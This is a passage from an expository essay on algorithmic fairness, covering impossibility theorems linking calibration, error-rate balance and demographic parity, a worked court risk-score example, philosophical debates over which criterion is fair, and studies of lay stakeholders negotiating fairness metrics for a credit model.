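The model assumes that the procedure knows the true probabilities. This strengthens the result, because a real tool can only estimate them. The theorem also covers human judges who give probabilities. Collecting more data helps only if the new features bring prediction close to certainty, or if the base rates turn out to be closer than the old records suggested.

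When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but it may not be useful. Giving everyone the base rate as their score meets them all, yet gives a judge no information about how individuals differ. The most accurate scores may still fail the balance conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if people with identical features must get identical scores, it can be computationally very hard (NP-complete) to determine whether any fair assignment is more informative than the base rate.

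A developer also cannot create the exception, equal base rates, by editing the records. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which researchers resampled hiring records to equalize base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

Two of the three conditions can hold together. The court could keep calibration and equalize the average scores of reoffenders by replacing the scores of about two thirds of the people in A, picked at random, with 0.50. That score is correct for them as a group, since half will reoffend. The average for A's reoffenders falls to 0.56, the same as in B. But the average for people in A who will not reoffend rises to 0.44, which widens the gap with B's 0.11. The court also loses information about the people whose scores it replaced. *On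 Fairness and Calibration* (2017) is an early follow-up on this conflict, and Smola and Smola list it among the proofs that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ.

A court might accept small differences instead. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most *f*(ε) or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(ε) in both groups. They give

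*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

The value of *f* is about 0.11 for a 1% error and about 0.32 for a 5% error. At 5%, the theorem places no constraint on A and B, because their base rates differ by only 0.30.

But this general bound is loose, and a direct calculation for A and B is much less encouraging. If the scores stay exactly calibrated and the groups' average scores may differ by up to 0.05, the two equations imply that reoffenders in A would need an average score of at least 0.92. Their present average is 0.68, so the court would need a far better tool.

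### Where demographic parity fits

Demographic parity conflicts with error-rate balance for a simple reason. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, write the share of a group that a tool flags as

share flagged = *p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × FPR,

where the detection rate is 1 − FNR. If both error rates are equal across groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

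gap in shares flagged = gap in base rates × (detection rate − FPR).

Under Rule 2, this is 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.20), or 18 percentage points, which matches the 50% and 32% in the table. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if the tool flags people with and without the outcome equally often, which would make it no better than random selection.

In one made-up example, a bank preselects mortgage applicants who seem likely to repay on time. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers are good payers, as are a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. If the bank selects 30% of all applicants by lottery, it selects equal shares of both groups and has equal error rates, but the lottery doesn't help it identify good payers. If it selects 70% of the good payers and 30% of the bad payers in each group, the error rates are still equal, but it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young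 ones. To select 30% of each group while still finding 70% of the good payers, it has to select 10% of the bad payers among experienced workers and 26% of those among young workers.

This conflict matters because officials can check demographic parity without knowing the true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights includes an equivalent check in its framework for systems that pick people for closer investigation. The researchers urge authorities to compare base rates before relying on the check. An authority that enforces equal shares without comparing base rates may create unequal error rates that it has no data to detect.

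The conflict is harder to avoid when the score must be calibrated. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so it averages 0.50 in A and 0.20 in B. The scores therefore can't have the same distribution in both groups, and at least one threshold must flag unequal shares. Perfect prediction resolves the conflict between calibration and balance but not this one, because a perfect tool still flags 500 people in A and 200 in B.

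The weaker form of predictive parity, which covers only flagged people, is compatible with demographic parity. The court could flag 80 people in each group, all with a score of 0.80. The share of people flagged and the reliability of a flag would then be the same in both groups, but the court would miss 87% of the reoffenders in A and 68% of those in B. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) looked for all compatible sets among seven common fairness measures. It found twelve to which no further measure could be added, seven containing two measures and five containing three.

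### The price of a useful tool

An exact theorem leaves open how far a useful tool has to depart from fairness. Smola and Smola derived a bound for tools that come close to both demographic parity and error-rate balance. For a yes-or-no decision, it is

detection rate − FPR ≤ (gap in shares flagged + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates.

The left side measures how much better than a lottery the tool is in either group. The top of the fraction is how much unfairness the parties will allow. If they allow five percentage points in total for A and B, the left side can be at most 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. A tool that caught 80% of reoffenders would have to wrongly flag at least 63% of everyone else. If the base rates were only five points apart, the same allowance would not limit the tool. The size of the conflict therefore depends heavily on the gap in base rates, so a single figure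 for the trade-off between fairness criteria would mean little.

Smola and Smola tested the bound on an income dataset comparing men and women, on COMPAS data, and on Californian census data comparing white and non-white respondents. They examined several established methods that try to remove information about group membership from the features while keeping what is useful for prediction. Most fell well short of the bound, so they lost more accuracy than the theory requires. A rule with separate, partly randomized thresholds for each group reached it.

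In all 30 test runs, requiring equal error rates did not reduce the tool's performance in the group that was harder to predict, where it could still do as well as any threshold rule on the same score. The requirement reduced performance in the group that was easier to predict, as it does under Rule 2, where A's figures stay the same and B's get worse.

Most fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups, such as the share flagged. The theorem in Smola and Smola's title shows that if the groups' features have different distributions, any finite list of such comparisons can come out equal while another comparison does not. This holds even if the base rates are equal. In a dispute among stakeholders, a critic who looks long enough can therefore find a disparity in almost any system. But the theorem treats every difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness,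 and the quantity that differs may be one that nobody has reason to care about.

### Searches for rules that nearly satisfy everyone

Developers often accept approximate fairness, so some researchers have looked for rules that come close to several criteria at once. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022), Hsu, Nandy and colleagues at LinkedIn and MIT built a program that adjusts a trained model's outputs. It searches for the best adjustment that keeps violations of demographic parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity small. They report improving on the different criteria at once with little loss of performance. This is consistent with the theorems, since a badly adjusted model can move closer to all three criteria even though it can never meet them all exactly.

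Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, made the strongest case that the conflict matters less in practice. They began with a formula for tools whose false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy each differ between groups by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of five points and base rates 30 points apart, 56% of all possible pairs of error rates meet these limits. By symmetry, half of those pairs belong to tools that do worse than guessing. More importantly, equal accuracy is easy to combine with equal error rates. Rule 2 has equal error rates and 80% accuracy in both groups, yet its predictive values are 80% and 50%. The formula therefore has little bearing on the conflict that Chouldechova identified.

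Their second analysis does concern predictive value. They had no formula for this case, so they used a computer to count the possible combinations of rates on a grid. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. The most combinations were possible when both groups' base rates were near 50%, and a 10-point difference between the groups was easier to accommodate near 50% than between base rates of 10% and 20%.

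They then used five real datasets: school examinations in Ukraine, student performance in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes risk in Bangladesh, and US census data. These gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups. For each combination, they checked whether some selection of *k* people could keep the false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value close across groups, without lowering the predictive value. They tried different values of *k*, since lenders and schools can often accept only a limited number of people. At least one value of *k* worked in 29 of the 32 cases.

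The range of workable selections varies widely between datasets. For travel times in the census data, racial groups had base rates up to 21 points apart, and selections of between 5% and 55% of people worked. In the diabetes data, where 90% of women and 45% of men had the condition, only selections of 5% to 10% worked. For the Ukrainian German examination, base rates of 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns left no workable selection. Dividing people by both race and sex, rather than by one alone, never shrinks the largest gap in base rates, so adding groups tends to make the task harder.

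The search chose people using their true outcomes, so it could pick exactly the right mixture of people with and without the outcome from each group. A lender cannot do this on the day of the application. The result shows that an acceptable list of people exists, but a model given only their features may be unable to produce it. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that can.

A tolerance in percentage points is also easier to meet when a tool flags few people. Suppose the court flags, by lottery, only a tenth of the people Rule 3 would flag. It wrongly flags 20 of the 500 people in A who will not reoffend (4%) and 8 of the 800 in B (1%). In both groups, it misses 92% of reoffenders and 67% of its flags are correct. Every gap is below five points, so the rule passes. Yet people in A who will not reoffend are still four times as likely to be flagged as such people in B. Bell and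 colleagues found that small selections are easier to make fair and attribute this to their higher predictive value. But flagging fewer people can be enough by itself, since the lottery leaves predictive value unchanged.

### Weights and average compatibility

*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets stakeholders assign weights to accuracy and eight fairness metrics, then trains a model for the weighted combination. The eight metrics come from choosing whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to accept differences in estimated merit as legitimate or treat them as signs of systemic disadvantage, and whether to cover everyone or only those who truly qualify for the favourable result.

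All eight metrics are ratios. The group metrics divide the disadvantaged group's average by the other group's, while the individual metrics average the ratios between matched pairs of people, one from each group. They are modelled on the "80% rule" in US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the best-off group's as evidence of adverse impact. In the court example, the favourable result is to not be flagged. Under Rule 1, 50% of A and 76% of B are not flagged, which gives a ratio of 0.66 and fails the 80% test. Among only the people who will not reoffend, the shares are 80% and 90%, which gives a ratio of 0.89 and passes. The same rule can therefore pass or fail depending on which people the metric covers.

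Rahman and colleagues applied their method to data on income, reoffending, credit and healthcare, and showed that changing the weights changes which metrics the model satisfies. The eight metrics do not include predictive parity or calibration, so these experiments do not measure the conflicts in the two famous theorems. Someone must also still choose the weights, which determine the compromise.

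*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Measuring and Explaining Metric Compatibility*, presented by Zhang, Yang and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, offers a way to measure how closely two metrics align. The method borrows the idea of coalitions from game theory, but its coalitions are combinations of attributes in the data, such as age and income, rather than groups of stakeholders. It represents each metric as a list of numbers for the effects of these combinations. It then scores the angle between two lists, giving 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

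Zhang and colleagues measured the compatibility between fairness and utility across six datasets, seven models and six methods for reducing bias, and found a median of about zero. They conclude that the two are often unrelated rather than opposed, and that a few simple combinations of attributes cause most of the conflict. Reducing bias weakened both the conflicts and the agreements between metrics, but did not eliminate the conflicts.

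This result concerns fairness and usefulness, whereas the theorems concern conflicts between fairness criteria. Even a median of zero between two fairness criteria would not contradict the theorems. If half the cases scored 0.5 and half −0.5, the median would be zero, but half the cases would involve a serious conflict. Two metrics that respond to unrelated attributes can also be impossible to equalize together, because the identity limits which combinations of rates are possible, whatever caused them. For A and B, equal detection and equal predictive value still mean a fourfold gap in false positive rates, even if the conflict is mild in the average dataset.

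## Why stakeholders want different criteria

One party may ask for error-rate balance and another for predictive parity because they want different outcomes, believe different things about the data, or disagree about what fairness requires. The theorems show that the criteria conflict, but they don't cover these reasons for preferring one over another. The disagreements can sound the same in a meeting, but they call for different remedies.

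### Different interests

According to *TL;DS*, a set of notes on the conference tutorial *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* (2018), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan matched three parties in the COMPAS dispute with three questions. The decision-maker asks how many of the flagged people will reoffend, the defendant asks how likely they are to be wrongly flagged, and society asks whether the flagged group is demographically balanced. If each party in the court example wants the same answer for groups A and B, the judge, as decision-maker, should favour Rule 3, which equalises the predictive values, and the defendant should favour Rule 2, which equalises the error rates. Society should reject all three rules, because each flags a larger share of A than of B.

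But the mapping doesn't explain why anyone would want the answers to be *equal*. Among defendants who will not reoffend, those in B have a 10% chance of being flagged under Rule 1 and a 20% chance under Rule 2, so they should prefer Rule 1. Those in A have a 20% chance under both rules and no reason to prefer either. If they consider only their own chances, neither group gains from moving to Rule 2, the only rule with error-rate balance. A lawyer for defendants in A who demands that balance must either care about equality for its own sake or hope that the court will comply by flagging fewer people in A. Defendants who will reoffend, by contrast, want the tool to miss them.

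*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) gives a reason why the people judged might want equality. In its model, each person belongs to one of two groups and has private circumstances that make crime more or less tempting. A rule decides whom to flag, based on each person's group and an imperfect signal of whether they broke the law. People know the rule when they choose whether to commit a crime. The rule is *envy-free* if nobody, before classification, would rather belong to the other group.

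Patty and Penn prove that a yes-or-no rule is envy-free exactly when it has error-rate balance, provided that people's preferences don't depend on their group. Under that condition, people care about their group only because it affects their chance of being flagged. That chance is the false positive rate for someone who obeys the law, and one minus the false negative rate for someone who breaks the law. If both rates are equal across groups, switching groups wouldn't change anyone's chance of being flagged. If either rate differs, somebody would be better off in the other group, because both groups in the model contain people who obey the law and people who break it. Under Rule 1, law-abiding people in A envy those in B. Under Rule 2, nobody envies anybody, but the court achieved this by making B worse off.

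Equal error rates would still leave group A envious of group B if a flag made people in A lose their jobs but had no effect on people in B. When there are more than two possible decisions, two groups can also face different errors without either envying the other. For example, if a court can release, supervise or detain people, a 20% chance of supervision may be exactly as bad as a 10% chance of detention.

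Predictive parity matters to people after classification, when others draw conclusions from the flag. Patty and Penn call a rule *prejudice-free* if nobody who has received a decision would rather belong to the other group. Suppose an employer learns that a job applicant was flagged under Rule 1. The applicant is 80% likely to reoffend if they come from A and 67% likely if they come from B, so a flagged applicant from A would rather be from B. For yes-or-no rules, the two criteria are equivalent if and only if the same perceived risk has the same consequences in both groups. The equivalence fails if employers turn away applicants from A at a level of risk they accept in applicants from B.

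Patty and Penn, like Morgenstern and Roth, use the stricter version of predictive parity. Rule 3 fails it because 25% of unflagged people in A reoffend, compared with 5% in B.

In Narayanan's mapping, predictive parity is the decision-maker's criterion. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) goes further in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, arguing that most definitions of fairness encode decision-makers' interests, such as profit. Patty and Penn's result suggests that criteria don't divide so neatly among stakeholders, because the same defendant can want error-rate balance before the assessment and predictive parity after it. The impossibility theorem generally rules out having both. Patty and Penn's model indicates what payoffs the people judged would have in a game between stakeholders, though it is not such a game, because no person's payoff depends on what the others do.

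### Different beliefs about the data

People with the same interests may still want different criteria if they disagree about what the records mean. A college wants students with potential but can observe only things like grades and test scores. One worldview, which computer scientists call "what you see is what you get", holds that such records preserve the real differences between people. The other, "we're all equal", holds that groups are essentially the same in the trait that matters, so a gap between their records is a sign of biased measurement.

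Stakeholders who believe the records are accurate have reason to treat people with similar records alike, whatever this does to the group totals. Those who believe the groups are equal and the records are distorted have reason to support demographic parity, which gives the groups equal results. Each policy does harm if the other belief is true. Demographic parity would turn away people whose better records are accurate, while treating similar records alike would carry any distortion into the decisions.

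The two worldviews help explain why someone might reject both ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures and ask for demographic parity. They don't explain the dispute between the two organizations, because error-rate balance and predictive parity both rely on the recorded outcome.

The choice of worldview can change which criteria a rule appears to violate. The court example has assumed so far that 500 people in A and 200 in B will reoffend. Suppose instead that 500 people in *each* group will reoffend, and that the police will catch all of them in A but only 200 in B. The other 300 offenders in B then appear in the records as law-abiding. If these 300 are spread evenly among the 800 people in B without a new arrest, 30 of the 80 people in B whom Rule 1 appeared to flag wrongly will reoffend, as will 270 of those it appeared to clear correctly.

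| Rule 1 | Group A | Group B in the records | Group B in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 24% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 67% | 79% |

The tool's flags are almost equally reliable in both groups, but it misses about three times as many reoffenders in B. Judged by the records, it appears to catch reoffenders equally well in both groups, and its flags appear less reliable in B. Demographic parity also looks more reasonable when judged by actual reoffending, because the groups reoffend at the same rate but the tool flags B half as often.

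*TL;DS* lists three possible reasons for unequal base rates: biased measurement, past injustice that caused a real difference (for example, through a cycle of poverty, unemployment and crime), and intrinsic differences between groups. It can be extremely hard to tell from a dataset how much of a gap comes from biased measurement and how much from past injustice. The notes also give an argument for demographic parity as the default in criminal justice. Officials have little information to correct arrest data with, so they should assume that the groups don't differ intrinsically. This argument assigns the burden of proof without showing whether the groups differ intrinsically, and a sceptic could place the burden on the other side.

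Better data could settle part of this disagreement. For instance, a city could estimate the base rates by investigating a random sample of welfare applications, rather than relying on which applicants its caseworkers found suspicious. But "we're all equal" can also be a moral claim that decisions should treat the groups as equal even if their results differ, because the cause may be outside people's control, such as a poor local school. Someone who holds this view can accept every figure in the records and still want demographic parity.

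### Whether one criterion is correct

Narayanan calls the search for one true definition of fairness unfruitful, because technical considerations cannot settle moral debates. Moral argument might still settle them.

The philosopher Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to do so by looking for a perfectly fair procedure that violates the criteria. If one exists, fairness cannot require those criteria. In his example, everyone receives a coin at random, and each coin has a label with its true chance of landing heads. People then go, also at random, into room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the label as the person's risk score, predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, and ignores the rooms. No other method can be expected to predict as well. Suppose that the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply:

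| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 people, label 0.75 | 10 people, label 0.60 |
| Of whom heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted tails | 8 people, label 0.125 | 10 people, label 0.40 |
| Of whom heads | 1 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

Ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems don't apply. Even so, error-rate balance, predictive parity and demographic parity all fail. These criteria fail because the coins in room A are easier to predict than those in room B, not because the algorithm treats the rooms differently. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, only calibration holds.

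The argument counts against Northpointe's predictive parity as much as against ProPublica's error rates. The example leaves open the possibility that fairness requires calibration, but doesn't prove it. Hedden separately argues for calibration on the grounds that a score should be equally strong evidence about anyone who receives it. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects even this requirement, because people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

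Hedden's conclusion is also limited to predictions. He accepts that a fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision, and that people sometimes have good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm because of its effects. One remedy he mentions is for decision-makers to use different risk thresholds for different groups. So even if he is right, a defence lawyer may have a sound complaint about whom the court detains.

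Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the coin example leaves out what is morally troubling about tools like COMPAS. Someone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but a court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly, so it estimates the risk from what other people did. They compare this with a car insurer that sets a driver's premium by the accidents of people of the same age instead of the driver's own record. In their view, people have a right to be treated as individuals, and predictions from other people's data infringe it.

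Other considerations can outweigh this right, so such predictions may still be acceptable if they prevent enough harm. But justifying them may also require that the harm of wrong predictions be proportionate across groups, and error-rate balance might achieve this. The coin example cannot rule this out, because nobody in it is scored on someone else's behaviour.

Some philosophers deny that such a right exists. Frederick Schauer, for example, argues that judging people by their own past also relies on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues answer that generalising about one person over time differs from generalising about many people. This distinction seems correct, but it doesn't establish that fairness requires error-rate balance, and they don't claim to know which criterion fairness does require.

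Hedden's second example is harder for defenders of error-rate balance to answer. It takes any calibrated algorithm that predicts real behaviour, such as reoffending, and randomly assigns the people it scores to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, yet the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. This remains true if the algorithm learned from other people's data. Race differs from room membership in its history and its effect on people's lives, as Hedden acknowledges. Defenders of error-rate balance would probably do better to rely on that difference than on the source of the probabilities.

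In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that predictive parity is the wrong kind of measure because it concerns what a judge should *believe* about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should *do*. She looks instead at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In Broward County, this ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so COMPAS erred more towards wrongly flagging Black defendants as high risk and towards missing white defendants who went on to reoffend.

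Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The data may be biased, or the tool may compound an earlier injustice. The suspicion can be wrong, as it would be for the coins, where the ratios are 3 and 1. She prefers to make the tool more accurate, which may require using race to determine which other facts are relevant. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants.

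Hedden agrees that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness. Narayanan (2025) has come to a similar view, writing in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness metrics are diagnostics at best and that nobody should impose them as constraints. If they are right, a gap in error rates should prompt an investigation, but closing the gap need not be the remedy.

Equalising the rates can also do harm. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) trains models to predict diabetes using US survey data on 18,000 patients. Medical research suggests that screening typically benefits a patient whose risk is above 1.5%. Applying this threshold to everyone means screening 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients, which violates demographic parity. Among patients with diabetes, it also misses 1.7% of those who are white but fewer than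 0.1% of those who are Asian.

A clinic could equalise the miss rates at 0.7% by screening white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. But it would then screen some white patients for whom the costs outweigh the benefits and turn away Asian patients who would benefit. Equalising the screening rates has much the same effect. Removing race from the model doesn't help either, because the model then underestimates the risk for Asian patients, and nearly 14% of them miss a worthwhile screening.

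The diabetes example is a strong argument against parity when a decision is meant to benefit the person judged. Doctor and patient both want screening when the risk is above 1.5%, so a single threshold is best for every patient, given the information the model uses. The argument is weaker for courts, which detain people for the benefit of others. A Stanford team quoted in *What is “Fair”?* in Issues in Science and Technology objects to parity in courts on moral grounds, because giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate equal treatment. This objection would hold even if nobody's health or safety suffered.

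Calibration doesn't guarantee good treatment either, as Sharad Goel argued in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. In the court example, a lazy developer could give everyone in A a score of 0.50 and keep the detailed scores for B. The scores would still be perfectly calibrated, but with the threshold of 0.28, the court would flag all 1,000 people in A, including the 500 who will not reoffend.

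### Which disagreements a game can represent

According to Issues in Science and Technology, the statistician Richard Berk and his co-authors concluded that stakeholders, not scientists, will have to settle the trade-offs between fairness criteria. That is reasonable when the parties agree on the facts but want different things. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a programme with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for defendants who might otherwise miss their hearings and risk jail. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The spending plan that most increases court appearances adds 730 and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides lowers the increase to 710.

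Chohlas-Wood and colleagues see no single correct choice here. A game can represent this dispute well, with the possible allocations as the outcomes and each party's ranking of them as its payoffs. The parties have much less to bargain over in the diabetes case, because if patients care only about their health, they should all accept the single threshold once somebody explains it.

Stakeholders need evidence to settle a factual dispute. Suppose one party believes that A's true base rate is 50% and another believes that it is 20%, the same as B's. They could agree to use 35%, but neither would believe it, and the tool's errors would still depend on the true rate. Game theory can predict what players with different beliefs will do, but an agreement between them is not evidence about crime.

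Stakeholders sometimes disagree partly because they mean different things by fairness. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues attribute part of the dispute over COMPAS to a lack of clarity about how each side was assessing fairness (*This Thing Called Fairness*, 2019). *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* treats biased predictions and unjust allocations as separate problems that need different solutions. A vendor who defends the predictions and a lawyer who attacks the detentions may both be right, in which case neither side's figures refute the other's.

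A game can model only part of a moral disagreement. It can include how strongly a party holds a principle and what the party would give up to uphold it. For example, the Participation Council in Amsterdam could be modeled as a player that prefers having no Smart Check to having any version of it. But this would treat the council's objection as a preference, whereas the council believed it was right about citizens' fundamental rights. Whether a settlement between such parties can be just is a separate question.

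It is often unclear whether stakeholders disagree because of their interests, beliefs or principles, since they have reasons to disguise interests as one of the other two. Narayanan reports that companies selling hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent audits of whether the software predicts job performance. Such a company may be better off debating fairness criteria than whether its product works.

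New evidence can help tell the motives apart. Suppose a good independent survey found that A and B commit crimes equally often. A vendor who sincerely trusted the arrest records would have to reconsider, while one protecting sales would look for another argument for the same tool.

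## Studies of people choosing and negotiating criteria

People give widely varying answers when asked which fairness criterion they prefer. In *Soliciting Stakeholders’ Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social-work students and four parents about a tool that predicts which children are at high risk of maltreatment. Each person said whether three criteria were appropriate for five characteristics, such as the family's race and the child's age. They approved of error-rate balance 67% of the time, demographic parity 43%, and leaving the characteristic out of the model 42%. The students and the parents showed the same pattern.

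Despite their support for error-rate balance, most participants objected to making the tool less accurate for one group so that its errors match another group's, which is how Rule 2 achieves the balance in the court example. They also understood the questions differently. Some took them to ask whether equal rates would be enough for fairness, others whether fairness requires equal rates, and others whether anyone should force the algorithm to produce them. When the participants compared 14 pairs of cases and said which child the tool should prioritise, they all agreed on only one pair.

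Voting is one way to deal with such disagreement. WeBuildAI, a 2019 system for allocating food donations, uses the Borda method, in which an option gets more points the higher a voter ranks it and the option with the most points wins. A vote produces a winner even if nobody changes their mind. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) studied whether people could also reach agreement by talking.

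### Eighteen people rank eight metrics

Luo and colleagues recruited 18 people without AI training, aged 18 to 47, and showed them a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The model had learned from a German dataset of 1,000 people and was right about 76% of 200 test cases. An interactive display explained eight metrics, which participants could apply to age, gender and foreign-worker status. Each participant then chose a top three. "Approved" in this table means that the model predicts good credit:

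| Metric | What it compares | First choices | In top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Approval rates among people with, say, the same type of job | 7 | 15 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The decision before and after changing only a person's recorded gender, age group or foreign-worker status | 6 | 8 |
| Consistency | The decisions for a person and the five most similar people | 5 | 10 |
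| Error-rate balance | Approval rates among good payers, and among bad payers | 1 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rates among good payers only | 1 | 7 |
| Predictive equality | Approval rates among bad payers only | 0 | 3 |
| Predictive parity | The share of approved people who are good payers | 0 | 3 |
| Demographic parity | Approval rates in the whole group | 0 | 2 |

(Two people had joint first choices, and one named three metrics for use in different circumstances. The table counts all of these.)

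No metric was the first choice of a majority, and the study concludes that people had no overall preference. But 15 of the 18 people ranked conditional statistical parity in their top three, which made it an obvious basis for a compromise. Only one person's first choice was error-rate balance or predictive parity, the two criteria at the centre of the COMPAS dispute.

People who favoured conditional parity wanted to compare applicants in similar circumstances. One participant with a management job wanted to be compared with other managers. Another objected that age affects a person's employment and credit history, so holding these constant can hide unfairness to the young. Supporters of counterfactual fairness said that age, gender and foreign-worker status should make no difference to the decision. A sceptic noticed that changing them had almost no effect on this model's decisions, because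 it gave them very little weight. If so, a bank could agree to counterfactual fairness and change almost none of its decisions. Consistency appealed to people who thought that applicants like them should get the same result, but five participants worried that nobody can define "similar" objectively.

The participants also chose how much unfairness they would accept. On average they allowed a gap of 9 percentage points between groups, with answers ranging from zero to 30, and 13 points between subgroups, such as young women and older men. They wanted the individual fairness metrics to reach 92%. Most people allowed some unfairness because they thought perfection was impossible, and some were more lenient with subgroups because subgroups are defined by more characteristics.

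### How three teams reached agreement

The researchers put people with similar preferences into different teams, so that each team would have something to negotiate. Two teams had six people, and Team 3 had five because one person missed the session. Each team had to agree unanimously on a metric or define a new one, without help from the researchers.

Team 1 narrowed the list by majority vote until its members were split three to three between conditional parity and counterfactual fairness. A supporter of counterfactual fairness objected that a group metric could give one of two people with the same income priority because of their group. A supporter of conditional parity replied that choosing individual fairness would be selfish. The team settled on conditional parity as the main test, with counterfactual fairness as a second check if someone complained.

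Team 2 got stuck when its members took turns defending their top three metrics and nobody changed their mind. One of them proposed a vote, but it failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. The same person then suggested using conditional parity first and an individual metric second. Five members wanted counterfactual fairness for the second step, while the sixth wanted to add consistency, so the team included both. When every member has a veto and adding a metric carries no penalty, the easiest way to satisfy the last person is to add the metric they want.

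Two people dominated the discussion in Team 3, one arguing for counterfactual fairness and the other for conditional parity. The team accepted the argument that a lender should remove the influence of age, gender and foreign-worker status before considering qualifications. It therefore put counterfactual fairness first and conditional parity second.

All three teams reached agreement by combining metrics. A vote giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third would have selected conditional parity alone, with 36 points. Consistency, which two of the teams left out, would have come second with 23, ahead of counterfactual fairness with 21.

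The teams had to choose metrics but not thresholds, so a member who would tolerate a gap of 2 points and another who would tolerate 25 could agree on conditional parity but still disagree about whether a given model passed.

### Whether the chosen metrics can be met together

None of these settlements conflicts with the impossibility theorems, because none includes error-rate balance, predictive parity or calibration. The chosen metrics don't depend on who repays, and a bank that approved everyone would satisfy all of them perfectly.

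Satisfying both counterfactual fairness and conditional parity is harder with a useful model. Suppose a bank approves skilled workers whose savings are above a certain level and ignores gender. Among skilled applicants, 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women have enough savings. Changing an applicant's recorded gender never changes the decision, so the rule passes the study's test of counterfactual fairness. But it fails conditional parity because the approval rates for skilled men and women differ by 20 percentage points. The bank could close the gap by accepting lower savings from women until 70 of them qualify. Then 20 of the approved women would have been refused if they had been recorded as men, so the rule would no longer be counterfactually fair.

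The bank could satisfy both metrics among skilled workers by approving all of them, whatever their savings, but it would then ignore useful information. Deciding by job alone might still not satisfy conditional parity, because the study calculated it separately for job, savings, employment and credit history, and men and women with the same savings may have different jobs and so different approval rates.

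Team 1 chose to use counterfactual fairness only when someone complains, so the two metrics need not hold at the same time. But if enough complaints succeed, the first metric could stop holding. Suppose 85 of the 100 skilled men have enough savings to meet the lower requirement for women. Fifteen of them were refused and can show that the bank would have approved them if they were women. If they all complain and win, the bank approves 85% of the men and 70% of the women, a gap of 15 percentage points. The solution works if the team tolerates a gap of that size, or if few people complain.

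One participant's personal top three did include both error-rate balance and predictive parity, the criteria that conflicted in the COMPAS dispute. This person would accept gaps of up to 20 points between groups. Rule 1 in the court example would meet that limit, since its gaps are 10 points in the false positive rate and 13 in predictive value. It would fail under the 10-point limit that the same person set for gaps between subgroups.

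### What people choose when they have more options

The researchers had chosen the eight metrics, so two later studies gave people more freedom. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people without AI expertise and analysed the choices of 26. Using the same German credit data, participants chose and ranked the features that mattered for fairness, matched each feature with a metric and a threshold, and could then change their ranking. The sessions took nearly two hours.

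AI experts who work with this dataset usually check age, gender and foreign-worker status. The participants chose six features on average and, between them, 19 of the 20 available. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 people each, but 15 also chose the feature that records whether the applicant gave a telephone number. One called its use "just nonsense". Others chose the purpose of the loan, because they thought an AI shouldn't prejudge how people want to spend money.

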